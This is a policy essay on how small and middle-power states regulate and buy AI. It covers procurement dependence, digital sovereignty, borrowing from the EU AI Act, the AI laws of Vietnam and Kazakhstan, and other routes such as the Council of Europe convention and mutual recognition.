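Governments routinely buy from companies they also regulate. Health ministries, for example, buy medicines from companies whose products a medicines agency can take off the market. A government that is a large customer can also demand a technical file or access for testing as a condition of the contract, years before a law makes them compulsory. South Korea's fines are so low that losing a government contract there would hurt a large AI company far more than being fined for breaking the law.

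Partnerships become a problem when the government cannot do without the company's product. Suppose a fault in a school chatbot causes €1 million of harm a month, and switching it off would cost the schools €3 million a month in disruption. A government with no alternative will probably leave it on, whatever the law says. If a second supplier could take over and the disruption cost only €500,000, suspending the faulty product would make sense. A supplier that knows the government can switch also has more reason to fix faults.

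Vietnam may find it difficult to switch suppliers. Its AI law requires important AI applications in essential sectors to run on national AI infrastructure, which the state and private companies are to build together. The Prime Minister issues the list of these applications. This arrangement gives the state more control over the applications, but it would be very hard to suspend a company that supplied a critical part of the infrastructure.

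### Tenders, separate regulators and open contracts

An open tender lets a government compare suppliers before it depends on one, and make compliance with the AI law a condition of bidding. Vietnam's preference for AI products in public tenders, however, doesn't depend on evidence of safety. Tenders don't help much with gifts, because if a sponsor pays for the licences, the education ministry may never have to consider whether another chatbot would be better. A government should therefore agree in advance what happens when the free period ends.

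Separating the body that promotes AI from the one that regulates it would do more, and it is the safeguard these countries most clearly lack. MediaLaws describes the Vietnamese state as regulator, promoter, financier and coordinator of AI. Kazakhstan has given even more roles to a single ministry. *AI Regulation And The Ministry Of Artificial Intelligence In Kazakhstan* (Amangeldy, 2026) reports that the ministry, set up in September 2025, develops and enforces the AI law, manages data centres and the national AI platform, and runs training programmes. If a company builds a faulty system on that platform, the ministry may have to investigate its own service as well as the company's product.

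The case for a single ministry is that a country with 20 AI experts has too few to split between two agencies. The country could still let another body decide cases involving the ministry's own suppliers. South Korea could use its existing data protection authority for this.

Publishing contracts is cheaper than creating an agency. The most useful parts to publish are the price, the length of the contract, what the supplier may do with the data, and how the state can end the agreement. The contract should also state that the government does not breach it by enforcing the AI law. Vietnam's law requires agencies to publish inspection findings and penalties, subject to other laws. If the contracts were public too, a journalist could check whether the ministry treated its suppliers more leniently than other companies that had broken the same rule.

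## Does aligning with EU rules weaken digital sovereignty?

Critics accuse governments of giving up digital sovereignty when they lose control over either their laws or the technology they use, so the effect of aligning with the EU depends on which kind of control the critics mean. A government that translated its AI law from the EU's may still run its own data centres. If a government can't switch off a supplier's faulty product, it has lost some control even if its own parliament wrote the country's AI law.

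### Three kinds of control

Authority to make rules means that a country's own institutions can pass, amend and repeal its AI laws. Control of infrastructure and data concerns who runs the data centres, models and databases a country relies on, and who can cut off access to them. The ability to change course means that a state can leave a supplier or drop a rule after committing to it, without severe losses.

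*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) uses the term "retained option value" for alternatives that are still technically, contractually and organisationally feasible. To leave a cloud provider, for instance, a ministry may have to rewrite its applications, move large data sets, replace the services that check users' identities, rebuild its customised models and retrain its staff. It may therefore be unable to leave in practice, even though it keeps full legal authority over the service.

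| What the government does | Authority to make rules | Control of infrastructure and data | Ability to change course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the EU's text into national law | Keeps it | Little effect | Parliament can amend the law, though companies and officials must readjust |
| Refers to EU rules "as amended" | Lets the EU make future changes | Little effect | Parliament must act to stop a change |
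| Joins the EU | Shares it, with a vote | Little effect from the AI Act | Only with other members, or by leaving |
| Joins the EEA | Accepts single-market rules without a vote | Little effect from the AI Act | Very limited |
| Relies on one foreign AI supplier | Keeps it | Loses much of it | Depends on the cost of switching |

The second row is easy to overlook because it can depend on two words in a statute. A country that had referred to the AI Act "as amended" would have automatically adopted the EU's 2026 postponement, along with the new ban and the narrower definition of a safety component. This is convenient if the country agrees with the changes. A parliament that wants the EU's text without later amendments would need to refer to a dated version.

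Copying the AI Act has little effect on the second kind of control, since the Act doesn't require anyone to buy European chips or store data in Europe. The larger threat is that a foreign government can cut off access to AI models. The policy analyst Leicht reports in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that in 2026 the US government used export controls in a dispute with Anthropic, effectively cutting off global access to the model Claude Fable 5. A hospital abroad that depended on the model would have lost it regardless of its country's AI law.

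Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* lists four ways to gain more control: specialise in part of the AI supply chain, align with a superpower, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. A country could try any of these with or without an EU-style law. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* suggests concentrating on critical and regulated sectors such as health care and transport, where reliability and control matter more than cost. A tiered law could help there by letting the government set conditions for the systems whose failure would do the most harm.

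All three kinds of control belong to the state, and citizens may gain nothing when the state has more control. Tran cites Daniel Mügge's finding that EU debates on AI sovereignty generally gave more weight to independence and competitiveness than to citizens' control. The question of whether citizens benefit also applies to countries that borrow from the EU.

### The charge of regulatory imperialism

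*How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, accuses the EU of "regulatory imperialism". According to ITIF's *Our Supporters* page, Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia each gave it more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. Copies of the EU's law would bind several of these companies. This is a reason to check the paper's figures, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

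ITIF argues that the EU uses access to its market to push poorer countries into adopting rules they had no part in writing and that suit a richer economy. Their governments then have to pay for regulators they can't afford. Local firms also have to pay for compliance, which their Western competitors have already done in Europe.

It is hard to dispute the complaint that non-EU countries have no part in making the rules. Guatemalans, for example, elect nobody to the European Parliament, yet a Guatemalan company that sells AI products in the EU must follow the AI Act. If such companies lobbied for the same rules at home, Guatemala, which has no AI law, could end up with one whose main choices Europeans had made for European reasons. The EU could reduce the problem by studying how its digital laws affect poorer trading partners and consulting them before it legislates.

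The problem is worse with technical standards. CEN and CENELEC, which write the European standards for the Act, are made up of national standards bodies from Europe. Serbia's and Turkey's are members, so their experts can join the drafting committees, but Guatemala's, Brazil's and Vietnam's are not. A non-member country that adopts these standards has no seat on the committees that decide, for example, how to test a hiring tool for bias.

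ITIF's claim of coercion is weaker. Its main example is the GDPR's adequacy decisions, which let personal data flow freely out of the EU. ITIF points out that India, Kenya, Brazil and South Africa passed GDPR-style laws without getting such a decision, even though the EU had actively supported Kenya's bill. The Commission soon proposed one for Brazil, in September 2025. The AI Act offers no similar reward to countries that copy it, so the EU has less to withhold. ITIF itself reports that India and South Africa chose not to follow the EU's model for AI.

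The paper's evidence on costs concerns the GDPR, and some of it is poor. ITIF cites a study that attributes a 9.1% fall in South Africa's gross output between 2013 and 2018 to restrictions on data flows. The GDPR only began to apply in May 2018, so it can't explain much of that fall. ITIF also writes that the EU has created no company worth more than €1 billion in the past 50 years, but the figure in the report it cites, by the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi, is €100 billion.

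Kenya's data protection authority reported a 76% shortfall in the resources it needed for its 2022–2025 plan. Cape Verde's authority issued more than 1,300 authorisations for data transfers in 2022 but no fines. In Brazil, 17 Western companies were selling privacy technology by 2021, up from none, compared with four Brazilian companies. An AI law could similarly lead European auditors and software firms to sell compliance services to Brazilian employers.

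Small economies also pay more per product, because much of the cost of a regulator is fixed. If a competent authority costs at least €1 million a year, that is at least €1,000 per system in a country with 1,000 high-risk systems, but at least €20,000 in a country with 50. However, this is an argument against elaborate AI laws in general, because a small country that designed its own equally demanding law would have to pay for the same authority and do more drafting.

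### What a small state can gain

A government gains little from full authority over the text of a law if foreign companies would rather leave than comply. Suppose a vendor makes €100,000 a year selling hiring software in Guatemala. If the government asks for the technical file the vendor has prepared for the EU, with a translation and a few local additions, compliance might cost €20,000 a year and the vendor will stay. If Guatemala designs its own tests and documents and compliance costs €150,000, the vendor will leave. By asking for roughly what the EU requires, the government gets information about the product that it probably couldn't have obtained otherwise.

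Alignment could also let a small state benefit from a stronger regulator's powers. Schwab and colleagues describe an idea from Iradukunda's work on the EU's code for general-purpose AI models. A country such as Kenya would keep a database of serious AI incidents, sorted by the code's categories of harm, and share it with the EU's AI Office. The Office can question a developer, test its model, and restrict or withdraw the model in the EU. Kenya could hardly use such powers against an American company on its own. But the Office answers to the EU and may ignore a Kenyan report, and an order to withdraw a model from the EU would not remove it from Kenya. Schwab and colleagues also warn that the better-resourced partner in such arrangements tends to set the agenda.

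Switzerland gets some of the benefit of the EU's AI Act without copying it. An expert consulted by Schwab and colleagues said the country has no rules on general-purpose AI because it relies on the Act's reach. This approach makes sense for a country whose suppliers nearly all sell in the EU too, but it would work less well where many products come from companies with no European customers.

Aligning with EU rules gives a country no leverage when it needs something the EU hasn't asked for. Many Guatemalans speak K'iche' or another Mayan language, and documentation prepared for the EU won't show whether a chatbot for welfare claims works in those languages. Guatemala would have to demand that test on its own. It could still save effort by borrowing the EU's documentation requirements and spending its scarce drafting time on additions like this.

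Many small states also lack the staff to write a complicated law from scratch. Vietnam is larger, but it drafted its AI law in three months, according to *Vietnam's New AI Law Balances Innovation Push With Tight State Control* (Le, 2026). That would have been difficult without foreign models. Borrowing still left the government free to write the parts it cared about most.

### Vietnam's sovereignty chapter

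Vietnam's law has a chapter on "national artificial intelligence sovereignty" that deals almost entirely with infrastructure, data and technology. In VGP's translation, the state must invest in computing capacity, general-purpose models, and language models for Vietnamese and the country's minority languages. The state will build a National Database for Artificial Intelligence for training and testing models. Ministries and provinces must connect their databases to it, and the law encourages companies to share theirs by agreement.

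The Prime Minister approved the priority data sets on 6 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *List of datasets for development of Artificial Intelligence in essential fields* (2026). A national fund will support infrastructure, research, companies and training, and its purposes include defence and security. VOV's *Vietnam to establish national AI development fund* reports that the government planned a separate decree on how the fund would work.

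Some digital sovereignty measures could help ordinary people. Speakers of a minority language, for example, may never get a good AI system if foreign companies see no profit in building one. Digital Policy Alert's *Prime Minister signed decree implementing Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Vietnam's April 2026 decree left out a general requirement for AI companies to operate locally, although important applications in essential sectors must still run on national infrastructure.

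But the National Database will be at the National Data Center. VietNamNet's *Vietnam launches national data center to lead digital governance* describes the center as supporting the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, in managing data. When inspectors demand files, logs or training data from companies, the law requires their requests to be necessary and proportionate, and officials must keep what they receive secret. The duty of secrecy covers source code and algorithms, which suggests that officials may sometimes obtain them, although companies normally don't have to disclose them.

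The ban on false content that could seriously harm national security or public order gives officials wide discretion. Le quotes two lawyers who think the drafters intended this breadth, which lets local authorities interpret the bans flexibly. She also describes a case from December 2025, before the AI law took effect, in which a court sentenced the Berlin-based journalist Le Trung Khoa in his absence to 17 years in prison for anti-government content. The indictment cited deepfakes of party and government leaders. Under the AI law, a company that failed to label such deepfakes properly could also be liable.

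The official list of high-risk systems, in force since 15 August 2026, also indicates the government's priorities. Morrison Foerster counts 46 systems: 31 in transport, seven under "ethnicity and religion", three in education, two each in health care and banking, and one in litigation. Unlike the EU's list, it has no category for employment or policing. Extra checks on AI that deals with ethnicity and religion could protect minorities from abuse, or they could help the state supervise what AI tells people about their faith. Citizens have few ways to insist that the checks be used to protect minorities, because the country is a one-party state with no independent courts.

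### Kazakhstan's national platform

Kazakhstan's law creates a national AI platform but no AI fund. The platform provides computing power and a controlled environment for building and testing models. The government appoints the platform's operator, and state bodies other than the security services must give the operator access to their data. The ministry decides which groups get priority access to the computers.

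The law's security rules also limit dependence on foreign services. High-risk systems that form part of critical information infrastructure must meet the same security requirements as state systems. For legally restricted data, agencies and companies must use "local" systems, which run on the owner's infrastructure without a connection to public networks, so a ministry can't enter restricted files into an American chatbot. But the country still depends on foreign technology, since the national supercomputer it launched in 2025 runs on Nvidia chips.

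The platform will also hold information about people. Under the amendments that accompany the law, reproduced by Zakonpravo, the platform's operator removes identifying details from the personal data collected for it. The same organisation therefore collects the data and decides whether it is anonymous enough. An independent check would be sensible, especially because other laws can override the AI law's bans on social scoring and on reading people's emotions without consent.

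Kazakhstan has less control over foreign companies than over domestic data. Khamidullina notes that the law does not make clear who is responsible when a transnational supplier such as OpenAI is involved. Kazakhstan may therefore find it easiest to pursue the local company that bought the model.

In both countries, the sovereignty provisions mostly strengthen the state. This partly helps citizens, who need a government that can keep hospitals running if a foreign supplier withdraws. But self-government also requires that people be able to find out how the state uses their data and object to it. Vietnam's best provisions for this are the impact reports that agencies must publish and the information rights of people affected by high-risk systems. Both resemble parts of the EU's Act. Copying more of the EU's rules on public authorities would probably give Vietnamese citizens more control.

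### Are such rules worth making at all?

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that countries without a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) gain little from trying to regulate how such models are built. He is writing for AI safety advocates who hope to influence American and Chinese developers through laws elsewhere. He points to the repeated delays to the EU's AI Act. If one of its rules ever became a real burden, he expects the affected developer would escape it by asking the US government for help.

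Leicht also thinks it is too late to repeat the GDPR's success, because laws of that kind spread best while mid-level officials can negotiate them without much political attention, and AI now gets a lot of it. In his view, a country that resists Washington over frontier models uses scarce influence on a benefit for the whole world. He would rather it prepare for AI-enabled crime and protect its economy from losing income to foreign AI companies. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, say middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

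Leicht is equally critical of self-sufficiency. A government that shuts out American models to protect weaker domestic ones makes every company that uses AI less competitive, and those companies then ask for protection too. Vietnam's plan for its own general-purpose models carries this risk if agencies have to use them even when better ones are available. Leicht does not object to a state wanting good evidence about the products it buys.

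Leicht's argument is much stronger against rules for the largest models than against risk tiers. When Brazil regulates a bank's credit-scoring tool, it does not need to influence research in San Francisco, because the bank is in Brazil and depends on a Brazilian licence. Leicht anticipates a version of this reply. He accepts that domestic laws formally set conditions for entering a market, but says that in a vital market those conditions change how companies develop AI. That may be true of the EU, but Colombia's market is probably too small to have that effect, so a Colombian law would mostly affect how people use AI in Colombia.

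Schwab and colleagues answer that states without frontier developers can close some gaps by themselves, without a treaty. Eleven of the 20 jurisdictions they studied have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on its findings. The others could change their bodies' mandates to grant that power. Nearly 70% of the absolute bans in the sample specify no way to detect a breach, and governments could add one. Dubai's international financial centre did something similar in 2026 by adding a certification scheme to its 2023 restrictions on autonomous systems.

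A government can also use powers it already has. Schwab and colleagues report that a bank can lose its licence for ignoring the AI guidance of the United Arab Emirates' central bank, even though the guidance isn't formally law. They add that most of the rules they found already govern AI use in places such as government offices, banks and online platforms, where Leicht wants these countries to concentrate.

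The two sides disagree about whether procurement rules already favour domestic models. Leicht writes that they do in large parts of Europe and East Asia. Schwab and colleagues found no such rule in their sample, but they were looking for rules about risk and could have missed measures meant to help industry. They also studied only texts, so they can't tell whether an evaluation body would use new powers against a large American developer, which would be much harder than using them against a local bank.

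### The Council of Europe's convention

Governments that want common rules without copying the EU have several other routes, such as the Council of Europe's AI convention, adopted in May 2024. The convention sets aims and leaves most of the means to each country. Public bodies must use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries must also address risks from private companies, either by applying the convention's duties to them or by taking other measures. The convention has no risk tiers or conformity assessments, and it exempts national security. A country could therefore comply by amending several existing laws, as Switzerland plans to do.

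The Council of Europe's 46 members negotiated the convention with the EU and eleven other states: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. Peru thus had a say in the convention, unlike in the AI Act. African governments had no say, so for them joining would again mean accepting rules that others wrote. Schwab and colleagues note that Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers only in 2025, after the negotiations had ended.

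The EU, the UK, the United States and Israel signed the convention on the day it opened for signature, 5 September 2024, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The convention binds only states that ratify it, and by mid-2025 none had. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from Council of Europe members. Switzerland has promised to ratify but must first change its own laws.

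### Standards, regional rules and mutual recognition

Poorer countries have a formal vote on international standards. National bodies from around the world can join ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations, and each participating member of a committee has one vote, so Kenya's counts as much as Germany's. But influence also depends on having experts who can attend years of meetings, and large companies can afford to send many more of them. An international standard also may not satisfy the EU. In 2023, ISO and IEC published a standard on managing AI, but European standards bodies still wrote their own quality management standard for the AI Act.

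The African Union's Continental AI Strategy gives African governments a text of their own. The Union's Executive Council endorsed it in July 2024, and it covers 2025 to 2030. It presents AI mainly as a means of development, with plans for skills, data, infrastructure and investment alongside protection from harm. It recommends that governments write national strategies and rules, but it isn't binding and creates no regulator.

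A binding African text could take much longer. African states adopted the Malabo Convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, but it entered into force only in 2023. ITIF criticises Kenya for borrowing from the GDPR in 2019 when the African Union already had this convention, but Kenya would have had to wait four more years for it to take effect.

Regional rules would still be worth having because they increase a small country's bargaining power. The vendor that would leave Guatemala to avoid €150,000 of extra tests would probably pay for them if passing them opened ten similar markets worth a combined €1 million a year. ITIF prefers a looser model, based on Asia-Pacific privacy arrangements in which authorities help each other with enforcement but keep their own laws. This model protects each country's authority better, but a vendor may still have to meet ten different sets of requirements.

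Mutual recognition usually means that countries keep their own rules and accept each other's testing bodies. A Vietnamese laboratory might test a medical AI system against EU requirements, and a European one might test against Vietnam's. Article 39 of the AI Act allows this if the EU has an agreement with the other country, though it doesn't help with most hiring and credit tools. In a more ambitious version, each side would accept products that meet the other's rules. Few governments would agree to that unless the rules were already similar, so it would bring back the pressure to align.

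Recognition also depends on the EU's goodwill. Switzerland has had an agreement with the EU on product testing since 2002, and it rewrote its medical device rules to match the EU's new ones. In May 2021 the Swiss government broke off talks on a wider treaty, and the EU did not update the agreement to cover the new device rules. Swiss manufacturers then had to appoint representatives in the EU and relabel their products to keep selling there, although the rules were nearly the same.
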